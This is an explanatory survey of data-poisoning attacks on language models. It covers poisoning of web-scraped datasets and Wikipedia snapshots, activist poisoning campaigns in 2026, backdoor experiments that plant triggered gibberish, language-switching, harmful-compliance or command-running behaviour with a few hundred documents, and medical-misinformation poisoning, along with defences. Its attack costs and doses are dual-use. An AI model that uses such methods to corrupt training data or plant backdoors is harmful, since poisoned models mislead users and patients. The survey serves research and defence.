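This answers the objection about large laboratories well for public datasets and for the many training sets that use Wikipedia snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public text collection. A laboratory that crawls the web privately and filters what it finds still collects pages that strangers wrote, but the attacker can be much less certain that false data will get into the training set. The paper's new contribution was a way to guarantee this, and without that guarantee the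 attacker can only publish pages and hope they are included.

### Fixes, and what maintainers did with them

Carlini and colleagues proposed protecting lists of links with content hashes. A cryptographic hash function $H$ turns a file into a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The maintainer computes $h_i = H(x_i)$ for each image $x_i$ and publishes it in the list. A user who later downloads $x_i'$ from the same address keeps it only if $H(x_i') = h_i$. This stops an attacker who takes over an address after the maintainer has hashed the image, but it doesn't detect an image that was already poisoned by then.

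The check also rejects images that have changed harmlessly. Carlini and colleagues had the original 3.3 million images of CC-3M from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the addresses still served an image, but only 1.1 million of the images matched the originals exactly. Website owners may have resized or re-encoded many of the other 1.8 million, and a strict check would discard them all, leaving a third of the dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more images, but the researchers don't think they would stop a deliberate attacker.

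The conference reviewers who accepted the paper complained that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks these checks. Their reply seems right in practice, and the reviewers' point mainly shows how easy the problem would have been to fix.

Six of the ten datasets now come with hashes of their images: CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three larger LAION lists. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, which made about three-quarters of the download requests they logged, but users have to choose to use it. Carlini and colleagues say LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one. FaceScrub and later versions of PubFig already included hashes, but nearly all the popular download scripts ignored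 them. Three more large datasets appeared without hashes after the paper's first release, and an attacker with $1,000 could have bought at least 0.01% of each.

For snapshots, the remedy is to make the attacker's edit survive longer. One option is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. If moderators take an average time $\Delta$ to catch a bad edit and the copying lasts for a time $T$, this protects a share of about

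$$1 - \frac{\Delta}{T}$$

of the articles. With the 2.5 hours that Carlini and colleagues estimated for English Wikipedia and a 24-hour copying period, that is about 90%. The other option is to hold the finished snapshot back and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%.

Both remedies depend on a human noticing the edit. They work less well for neglected articles and for languages with few moderators, and an attacker with several accounts could keep restoring the edit. Changes that look fine to a reader might never be caught. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues mention no change to the snapshots in the 2024 version of their paper.

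They had no comparable fix for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. It has no moderators and no trusted earlier copy to compare against, and a web page can legitimately change completely overnight. One idea is to trust an image's caption only if many separate sites agree on it, which would force an attacker to control many sites.

### The campaigns of 2026

Carlini and colleagues found no one using these routes in secret. In 2026, several groups began trying to poison training data more crudely, by publishing junk and waiting for scrapers to collect it. Unlike state propaganda sites, they mostly advertise what they are doing.

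Poison Fountain, a project launched in January, asks website owners to hide links to corrupted data where AI companies' crawlers will find them. The data is reportedly code containing bugs. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a source told *The Register* the project's members work for major US AI companies. On its website, the project calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says it wants "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". Landymore cautioned that nobody yet knew how many sites would join, or whether AI companies could filter the data out.

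The Reddit community r/poisonai, also founded in January, is more of a running joke. Its members post absurd fake news, such as a US Food and Drug Administration ruling that a vanilla soy latte is legally a three-bean soup. It had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* describes its purpose as showing how readily AI systems present falsehoods as fact. Others in the movement hope that enough bad data will make future models too unreliable to use, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August.

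Wilkowski's Polish-language review *AI poisoning* (2026) discusses some supporters' argument that data poisoning is civil disobedience by creative workers whose livelihoods AI threatens, in the tradition of strikes, boycotts and Rosa Parks's refusal to give up her bus seat.

The community's best-documented success came in June, when Search Assist, an AI feature of the search engine DuckDuckGo, gave an answer saying that Donald Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, had died of rabies. Vance's death by rabies was a favourite story on r/poisonai. The answer cited a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). DuckDuckGo corrected the answer, said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and promised updates. WKNA49 may also have fooled at least one journalist, since Tom's Guide called it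 an official news channel.

The evidence suggests that DuckDuckGo's false answer came from web retrieval rather than from what its language model had learned, although AdNews wrote that the model had "absorbed" the hoax. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and writes a short answer from what it finds, with links to one or two sources. The fabricated death was dated 7 June and the incident 25 June, which leaves hardly any time to train a new model on the story and release it. Dellinger (2026) pointed out in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* that DuckDuckGo also relies on other companies' models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. DuckDuckGo could correct the answer without retraining any of them.

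The episode shows that a joke can get from a forum to a search answer within weeks. None of these reports contains evidence that a campaign has measurably damaged a trained model. Showing that would require finding the planted falsehood in a model's answers with web search switched off, or comparing models trained with and without the material. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that an attacker needs little published material to influence how an AI system presents a subject. That fits the DuckDuckGo case, but how many documents it takes to change a model in training is a separate question that needs experiments. Ford also thinks AI companies will tolerate some poisoned material on Reddit because its ordinary conversations are so useful for training.

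Reddit has not acted against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the community is clearly satire, so its posts would not generally count as misleading under the site's rules. Readers of the forum can see the joke, but most of the clues are missing when a search assistant repeats the same claim in two neutral sentences with a link.

The critics' worry about collateral damage has some merit here. TechRadar warned of a "huge risk" of it, and the AI Incident Database lists the general public among those allegedly harmed by the rabies answer, alongside the politicians named in it. If Poison Fountain worked as intended, the bugs would appear first in the work of people using coding assistants, many of whom have no say in how AI companies collect data. Wilkowski doubts that such attacks work as resistance. Artists can alter their own pictures with protective tools such as Glaze and Nightshade,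 but he cites research finding that these give a false sense of security, because the artist must settle on one protection and a determined copier can try many ways around it. Companies can also fix whatever weaknesses an attack exposes, and their systems keep improving, which is what threatens creative workers.

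## The 250-document experiment on language model pretraining

Researchers used to assume that a backdoor needs a fixed share of the pretraining data, so that larger training sets would dilute it. In 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption and found that it was wrong for one simple backdoor.

### The earlier benchmark of 0.1%

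The usual reference point was *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, by Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024). They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then put the models through ordinary post-training to see which effects of the poisoning survived.

Three of the four attacks were backdoors. One made the model produce gibberish, one made it repeat its prompt (which may contain private information), and one was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The fourth attack had no trigger and biased the model's answers to particular comparisons, such as which of two brands makes better printers. All the attacks except the harmful-request backdoor had a measurable effect after post-training. The gibberish backdoor was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts with the trigger. It still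 clearly worked when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

Zhang and colleagues thought an attacker could poison 0.1% of a pretraining dataset by tampering with Wikipedia snapshots, but for the largest datasets that means planting billions of tokens.

Their design could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned tokens or the number of them. Every model trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.001% always meant 1 million poisoned tokens. To tell which mattered, someone had to keep the amount of poison fixed and vary the amount of clean text.

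### Seventy-two models

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio known as "Chinchilla-optimal" that aims to make the best use of a computing budget. This meant 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. For each combination they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, placed at random in the training data, and they repeated each setup with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

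The backdoor again made the model emit gibberish after a trigger. Anthropic says the team chose it because its success is easy to measure and shows up during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for instance, can be measured reliably only after fine-tuning.

To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. If a language model gives each token $w_t$ the probability $p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$ in view of the tokens before it, the perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

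$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 20 equally likely options. Random tokens score in the hundreds, far higher than fluent prose. Perplexity is a good measure for this backdoor but would miss most others, since fluent text can be just as predictable when it is false.

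Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. An increase of more than 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down. The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. In Anthropic's charts, the increase with 250 documents was about 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 520 for the others by the end of training. With 500 documents, the increase ended between about 355 and 460 at all four sizes. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

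The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}.$$

The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion. The share was almost 22 times smaller for the largest model, but the backdoor was no weaker. Under the old 0.1% benchmark, an attacker would have needed 260 million tokens to poison the largest model, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

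Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which might have cancelled out the effect of the extra clean data. The half-size and double-size datasets help to rule this out. The 600-million-parameter model began producing gibberish after training on roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, whether the dataset contained 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens. But this comparison covers only a fourfold range of clean data. Across the wider range, the models grew along with the datasets, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effects of the two.

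### Batches and gradient steps

Full pretraining runs are expensive, so the team did its follow-up tests on Pythia, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter version from the halfway point and planted a different backdoor. This one made the model switch from English to German, a more specific change than producing gibberish.

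Training software processes text in batches and updates the model's parameters once per batch, in what is called a gradient step, based on the average over the whole batch. Souly and colleagues varied the share of poison in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such batches appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). Overall poisoning rates ranged from 0.1% to 5%. The attack success rate again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, but the attack needed more of them in total when poison made up a larger share of each poisoned batch.

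The researchers hypothesize that a model has to take a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A hundred poisoned examples produce one such step if they are all in the same batch, but a hundred steps if each is in a separate batch.

This would explain why the number of documents matters in pretraining. Pythia's full training took 143,000 batches. If 250 poisoned documents were spread randomly across those batches, there would be about an 80% chance that no two shared a batch. The number of poisoned training steps would then equal the number of poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them.

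The hypothesis is still untested, and the number of steps cannot be the only factor. In another test, four batches made up entirely of poison planted the German backdoor in only four steps, but those batches held more than 4,000 examples. The result was the same whether the model had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches.

### How the backdoor fades

Souly and colleagues trained Pythia on poisoned data until the German backdoor worked almost every time, then continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor's success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such cases and declined to generalise from them.

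In a separate run, the researchers added the poison near the end of Pythia's training schedule and finished the schedule on clean data. The backdoor's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean training steps, so most of the drop came early and the rest took much longer. As the backdoor weakened, the model also stopped reacting to phrases that merely resembled the trigger.

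Fine-tuning on clean data had a stronger effect. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero, regardless of the amount of poison. This is consistent with the main experiment, where the poison was spread throughout training, so each new poisoned document could restore the effect that clean data had begun to weaken.

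Training aimed directly at the planted behaviour worked much faster. The team fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the backdoor almost disappeared. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model with a similar backdoor, about 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Developers could use this method without knowing the trigger, but they would need to know roughly what the attacker wanted. That may be why the harmful-request backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' study disappeared in post-training while the gibberish backdoor survived. Safety training includes many examples of refusing harmful requests, but developers have no particular reason to train a model against producing gibberish.

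### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Success depended largely on the number of poisoned examples and little on the amount of clean data. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Its German backdoor passed an 80% success rate with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

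The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, mattered more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the learning rate sixteenfold raised the number of poisoned examples needed to attack GPT-3.5 Turbo from 20 to 90.

The team fitted equations to these results. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grew roughly as $\log \log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset. This function rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as $n$ goes from 1,000 to 100,000. For Pythia, the fitted equation did not include dataset size. The researchers warn that other equations would fit the same range about as well, so their equations should not be used to predict what happens at much larger sizes.

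### Later tests of count against share

Several later experiments also found a threshold in the number of poisoned items. *The 'Sure' Trap* (November 2025) fine-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters so that a trigger made them agree to harmful requests. It reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

In the most systematic test, *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent 161 times to plant a hidden extra action that the agent takes on cue. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when poison made up nearly half the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. Near this threshold, chance played a large part. Four runs that differed only in random seed had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

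Clean data did affect how selective the backdoor was. In 31 of the 36 successful runs where poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, the model performed the hidden action on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 runs were that selective.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) put the figure of 250 to its hardest test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They tried to make agents run an attacker's command and measured success after full post-training. With 250 documents, the attack never worked at any of three model sizes. The comparison is a little unfair because, judging by the reported rates, these documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so 250 of them held roughly an eighth as much text as in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 documents, with slightly more text than Souly and colleagues used, did hardly any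 better.

| Experiment | Stage | Planted behaviour | Training data | Poisoned items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Between 100 and 250 |
| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | Answering in German | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 |
| *The 'Sure' Trap* | Fine-tuning | Agreeing to harmful requests | 1,000 to 10,000 examples | About 50 |
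| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Hidden extra action | 795 to 3,181 clean examples | 750 to 1,000 |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, then post-training | Running a command | 15 to 100 billion tokens | 2,500 worked on under 2% of prompts |

Hu and colleagues' runs with 50,000 poisoned documents fit neither theory. With the same kind of trigger, the success rate was 0.6% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 20.8% for the 1.7-billion one and 0.8% for the 4-billion one. The number of poisoned documents was the same for all three, while their share of the training data fell from 0.07% for the smallest model to 0.01% for the largest. Each rate comes from a single run, with a success counted if any of 32 attempts produced the command. Repeated runs at other settings varied widely, so the order of the three rates is weak evidence for or against either theory.

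In one clear exception, the share of poisoned data decided the outcome rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that makes a model tend to mention Catholicism, and 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 had the same effect as 4,000 among 10,000. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, also cite an earlier study of human-preference data in which a general-purpose backdoor failed when less than about 5% of the data was poisoned.

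The share also matters for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining data at random, with no trigger, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, the relative increase in perplexity was approximately

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

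where $C$ and $a$ varied with model size and training time. So for a given model, more clean data would mean less damage.

A plausible explanation is that training on ordinary documents constantly reinforces normal writing, which counteracts general damage or a bias that applies everywhere. But those documents almost never contain a rare trigger, so they would do little to weaken the response to it that the model learns from poisoned documents.

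### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can even help a backdoor. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers from another model that had been told to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and every request for them included the same user name, which served as the trigger. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists to the training data, requested under other names or none, the model gave German answers to 72% of prompts with the trigger name and to none of the others.

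Their explanation is that in the poisoned data alone, the trigger and the task always occur together, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. Clean examples of the same task settle the question. In a simplified statistical model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With the paper's illustrative values ($a = 50$, $c = 1{,}500$), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L \approx 0.03$. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to about 0.76.

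As $n_c$ grows, the last term vanishes and $L$ approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. This would explain why the count matters, but the evidence comes mostly from fine-tuning two small language models. The effect also weakened again once batches held fewer than one poisoned example on average, and poison in pretraining data is normally much sparser than that.

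Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a different theory, based on a single artificial neuron that classifies inputs into two groups. They ask how strong a trigger must be when a share $\pi$ of one group is poisoned. If the model can only reweight fixed features, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$. If it can learn a new feature that detects the trigger, as modern networks can, the required strength grows only as $\pi^{-1/4}$, so making the poison a hundred times rarer requires a trigger about three times as strong, instead of ten times.

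They describe this as consistent with a near-constant number of documents, but it explains only part of the result. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the poisoned share fell 22-fold. The theory would require the trigger to become about twice as strong over that range, but it stayed the same.

### From 13 billion parameters to frontier models

The experiments don't show that 250 web pages could plant a backdoor in any leading AI system.

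The result may not hold for much larger amounts of training data. The datasets in the main experiment ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, a factor of about 43. Going from there to 11 trillion tokens, the earlier estimate for a 520-billion-parameter model, is another factor of 42, about as large as the factor across the whole tested range. With 250 poisoned documents, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data contained one about every billion tokens. In 11 trillion tokens, the average gap would be 44 billion. Pythia's backdoor started at nearly full strength and still weakened over 3,000 clean steps, or about 6 billion tokens. Nobody has shown that a model would retain the weak effect of a single document over a gap seven times as long.

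Model size does not have a consistent effect either. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports attempts to plant several kinds of backdoor in models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. A backdoor meant to change the sentiment of answers worked at 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion. One meant to cause misclassification worked well in most models, including the largest, but barely worked in Llama-3.1-8B.

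The planted behaviour, producing gibberish, was also about as simple as possible, and it does little harm beyond making the system useless for that request. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for backdoors that insert flaws into code or get around safety training, which earlier work found harder to plant. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that such behaviour can require far more poisoned documents.

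Finally, the 72 models had no post-training, which every commercial assistant receives. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor could survive post-training, but the lowest dose that clearly worked in their tests was 1 million tokens, more than twice the 420,000 tokens in 250 documents.

The experiment still means that developers cannot assume that adding clean text will make a backdoor ineffective. Limiting the share of poisoned text is also a poor safety standard if a tiny share can be enough. Anthropic argues that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers' main difficulty was always getting their text into a training set at all. That seems right for a laboratory that selects its sources carefully, but it is less reassuring for one that collects most of the public web, where a few hundred pages are much easier to place than the 155,000 that the old benchmark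 implied.

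## Medical falsehoods in pretraining text

The gibberish backdoor does nothing until somebody types the trigger, but a false statement can do harm without a trigger. If a model learns from its training text that a vaccine causes a disease it doesn't cause, anyone who asks about the vaccine may get a wrong answer. But the model also learns from all the accurate text about vaccines, which can counteract the falsehood.

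The best-known test of this kind of poisoning is *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, which Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They ran their experiments on the Pile in 2024.

### Replacing medical text in the Pile

Alber and colleagues first estimated how much of the Pile's medical content came from places where anyone can publish. They chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and searched the collection for all 60. TechSpot reports that they found more than 14 million references, in about 4.5% of all documents. Some of these documents came from moderated sources, such as the PubMed database of biomedical papers, and others from unmoderated web pages. About 27.4% of the medical concepts came from unmoderated sources, according to *Challenges of Implementing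 LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025). The moderated sources also contain errors, since PubMed still includes papers recommending treatments that doctors have abandoned.

The team then had GPT-3.5 write 150,000 false medical articles, which took 24 hours. In the first experiments, they replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields with misinformation and trained models on the altered data. These models gave more harmful answers on the targeted topics and on medical topics that the false articles did not cover.

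The researchers then looked for the smallest dose that would still have an effect. The lowest they report is 0.001%, for which they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate (Tangermann, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*). Clinicians judged the models' output for potential harm in a blinded review. Harmful content rose by 4.8% compared with a model trained on the original text. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, single out the clinicians' review as a step beyond the usual question-and-answer tests.

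Press reports also give the share of answers that were wrong. Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, a repost of an Ars Technica article, puts it at more than 10% when 0.01% of the data was false, and TechSpot puts it at over 7% when 0.001% was false. A small model trained on clean text would also get some medical answers wrong, so the 4.8% rise is a better guide to the poison's effect.

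That rise is modest evidence by itself. Carew, who summarised the paper for fellow physicians, gives a P value of 0.038, which means that if the poison had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 26. Larger doses also did harm, which makes a fluke less likely. But Carew points out that all the models learned from versions of one dataset.

NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, says on its website that they injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2. This must be a mistake, because outsiders have no access to GPT-4's training data, and the paper only estimates what an attack on LLaMA 2 would take. The researchers experimented on their own models. At the standard ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, 100 billion tokens would suit a model with about 5 billion parameters. The researchers estimated that attacking the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA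 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100.

The LLaMA 2 estimate multiplies the number of articles by 20 because the training set is 20 times larger. This scaling is valid only if the effect depends on the share of poisoned text. Souly and colleagues found that the number of documents matters instead for a gibberish backdoor, but for false facts the share seems the better guide. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) further trained finished models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on statements of 52 simple facts, some true and some false. When a tenth of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer in 5–9% of cases. When half were false, the rate was 27–33%, and it passed 55% only when at least 90% were false.

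True statements of a fact counteracted false ones. To affect a model, a medical falsehood probably has to be common relative to the other text on its subject, whatever the size of the whole collection. The comparison with pretraining is loose, though, because Churina and colleagues' extra training data contained only these facts.

### Why medical benchmarks missed the damage

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks. These tests mostly resemble multiple-choice exams covering all of medicine. A model can pick the right option and still write something dangerous when a patient asks an open question. The score is also an average over many questions, few of which concern any particular falsehood.

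A false fact can have little effect on such an average. Tian and Rizoiu, for example, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capital cities and tested it on MMLU, a general exam with 14,042 questions. If the altered facts made the model get ten more questions wrong, its score would fall by 0.07 percentage points.

The score fell by 4.39 points, but it fell almost as far in a copy of the model that Tian and Rizoiu had trained in exactly the same way on the true capitals. The difference of 0.31 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Training on a falsehood about the spleen lowered the score by 8 points, but the results of false and true training differed by only 0.2 points. Nearly all the damage came from the extra training itself, which made the model forget other things.

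Benchmarks are no better at revealing poisoned fine-tuning data. GPT-4o models fine-tuned on corrupted medical data scored close to clean versions on three medical exams, according to *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025). Heavy poisoning can, however, lower scores on some general tests. Churina and colleagues' models got worse at commonsense reasoning, although their scores on alignment tests barely changed.

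A developer who suspects a particular falsehood can ask the model about it, but the answer can mislead. Tian and Rizoiu found this with a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, based on the model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8–100% of direct tests. Yet in the game, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after truthful training. Other mistakes also increased. One model's accuracy in the game fell by 26.4 points, and the false capital accounted for only 10.3 of those points.

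The opposite failure is more worrying for anyone repairing a poisoned model. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu replaced true statements with false ones, then trained the model on the truth until it preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. Its accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than picking at random, while clean models given the same extra training reached 88.4%. This result comes from three runs of a single model. When the researchers added the false statements alongside the true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. That milder case is closer to Alber and colleagues' experiment, in which most of the original text about vaccines stayed in the Pile.

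### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking what the model writes, without changing the model. They used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things. For example, a link labelled "treats" might connect the drug metformin to type 2 diabetes.

After the model finishes an answer, a program finds the medical terms in it and extracts the claims that connect them. It then looks up each claim in a graph of established biomedical relations and flags the answer if the graph doesn't support any one of them. Suppose an answer recommends metformin for both type 2 diabetes and asthma. The program extracts two claims, finds only the first in the graph, and flags the answer. The check needs no access to the model's parameters or training data, and NYU Langone says it can run in near-real time on consumer hardware.

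In the researchers' test, the check caught 91.9% of harmful content. This is its sensitivity, also called recall. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really were harmful, was about 80%. Artsi and colleagues give 81.3%, but they also report an F1 score of 85.7%, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$. Solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.857 \times 0.919}{1.838 - 0.857} \approx 0.80.$$

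So about one flag in five was a false alarm. The proportion in real use depends on how common harmful answers are. If a share $h$ of the test items was harmful, the false-positive rate was

$$\text{FPR} = R \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} \cdot \frac{h}{1-h},$$

which comes to about 23% if half of them were. Now imagine a medical chatbot that gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful. With these rates, the check would catch 46 of the 50 and also flag about 218 of the 950 harmless ones, so only about one flag in six would be right. A hospital could use such flags to decide which answers a clinician should read first, but blocking every flagged answer would make the chatbot much less useful.

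The method can also miss errors and reject true claims. A link between a drug and a disease doesn't show whether a dose is right for a child or whether the answer left out a warning. The method can't distinguish a true discovery that is too recent for the graph from a fabricated claim, and it will approve an abandoned treatment if the graph still lists it.

A check can also miss a falsehood that comes back in a different form. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires of 2019–20. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fires of all kinds and charged 24 with lighting them deliberately. After this training, the claim of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text, but only seven of the 15 included the figure 183. A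 search for the planted number would have missed the other eight. A graph matches relations, so it could catch "arrested for arson" with any number, provided somebody had recorded what the police really did. If a falsehood leads a model to make a bad decision but never appears in its output, as in the capitals game, the check has no claim to look up.

### Larger models, post-training and web search

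Alber and colleagues tried to repair their poisoned models with prompt engineering, instruction tuning and retrieved medical text, but none of these solved the problem. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) later had more success with post-training in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They pretrained models on text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned to favour one of two rival companies, such as Pfizer over Moderna. After instruction tuning on clean data, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.

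If this trend continues, post-training would remove most of such a bias from much larger models. But Zhang and colleagues still measured a similar preference after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Preferring one vaccine maker to another is also a weaker belief than thinking a vaccine is dangerous, and may be easier to remove. Post-training probably weakens planted falsehoods in current assistants, but it would be rash to rely on it to erase them.

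Alber and colleagues also put the false articles directly into the training data, whereas an outsider has to get them past a developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated how often false claims posted as comments on web pages would get through, by simulating the comments on pages from Common Crawl. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. The software that extracts text kept 71.9% of the planted ones, and 5.5% of those passed the filters, so about 0.13% of all pages could have carried a false comment into the training data. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. This step removed cruder poison such as gibberish, but about two-thirds of the false claims survived it. A well-written falsehood can pass because it looks like ordinary prose and these filters check quality rather than truth.

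Many assistants now also search the web, so a medical falsehood may reach patients even if the model was never trained on it. In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania and described it in two blog posts and two preprints. They made the hoax obvious, and at least one preprint stated that the whole paper was made up. By April, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini were describing the disease as real, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. As in the DuckDuckGo case, the short delay suggests that the assistants found the falsehood through web search rather than training.

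More capable models don't seem to be immune to false text that reaches them this way. In *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026), researchers put misleading medical text in the prompts of strong models, and reviewers with clinical backgrounds judged 34 of 89 sampled answers to be wrong and potentially seriously harmful. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* argues that for tools that retrieve documents, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing risk than poisoned training data. That seems right for a hospital choosing a chatbot today, since a planted page can take effect at once. The hospital can also restrict which sources the chatbot searches, but it usually can't inspect the underlying model's training text.

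## Coding agents that inherit a planted command

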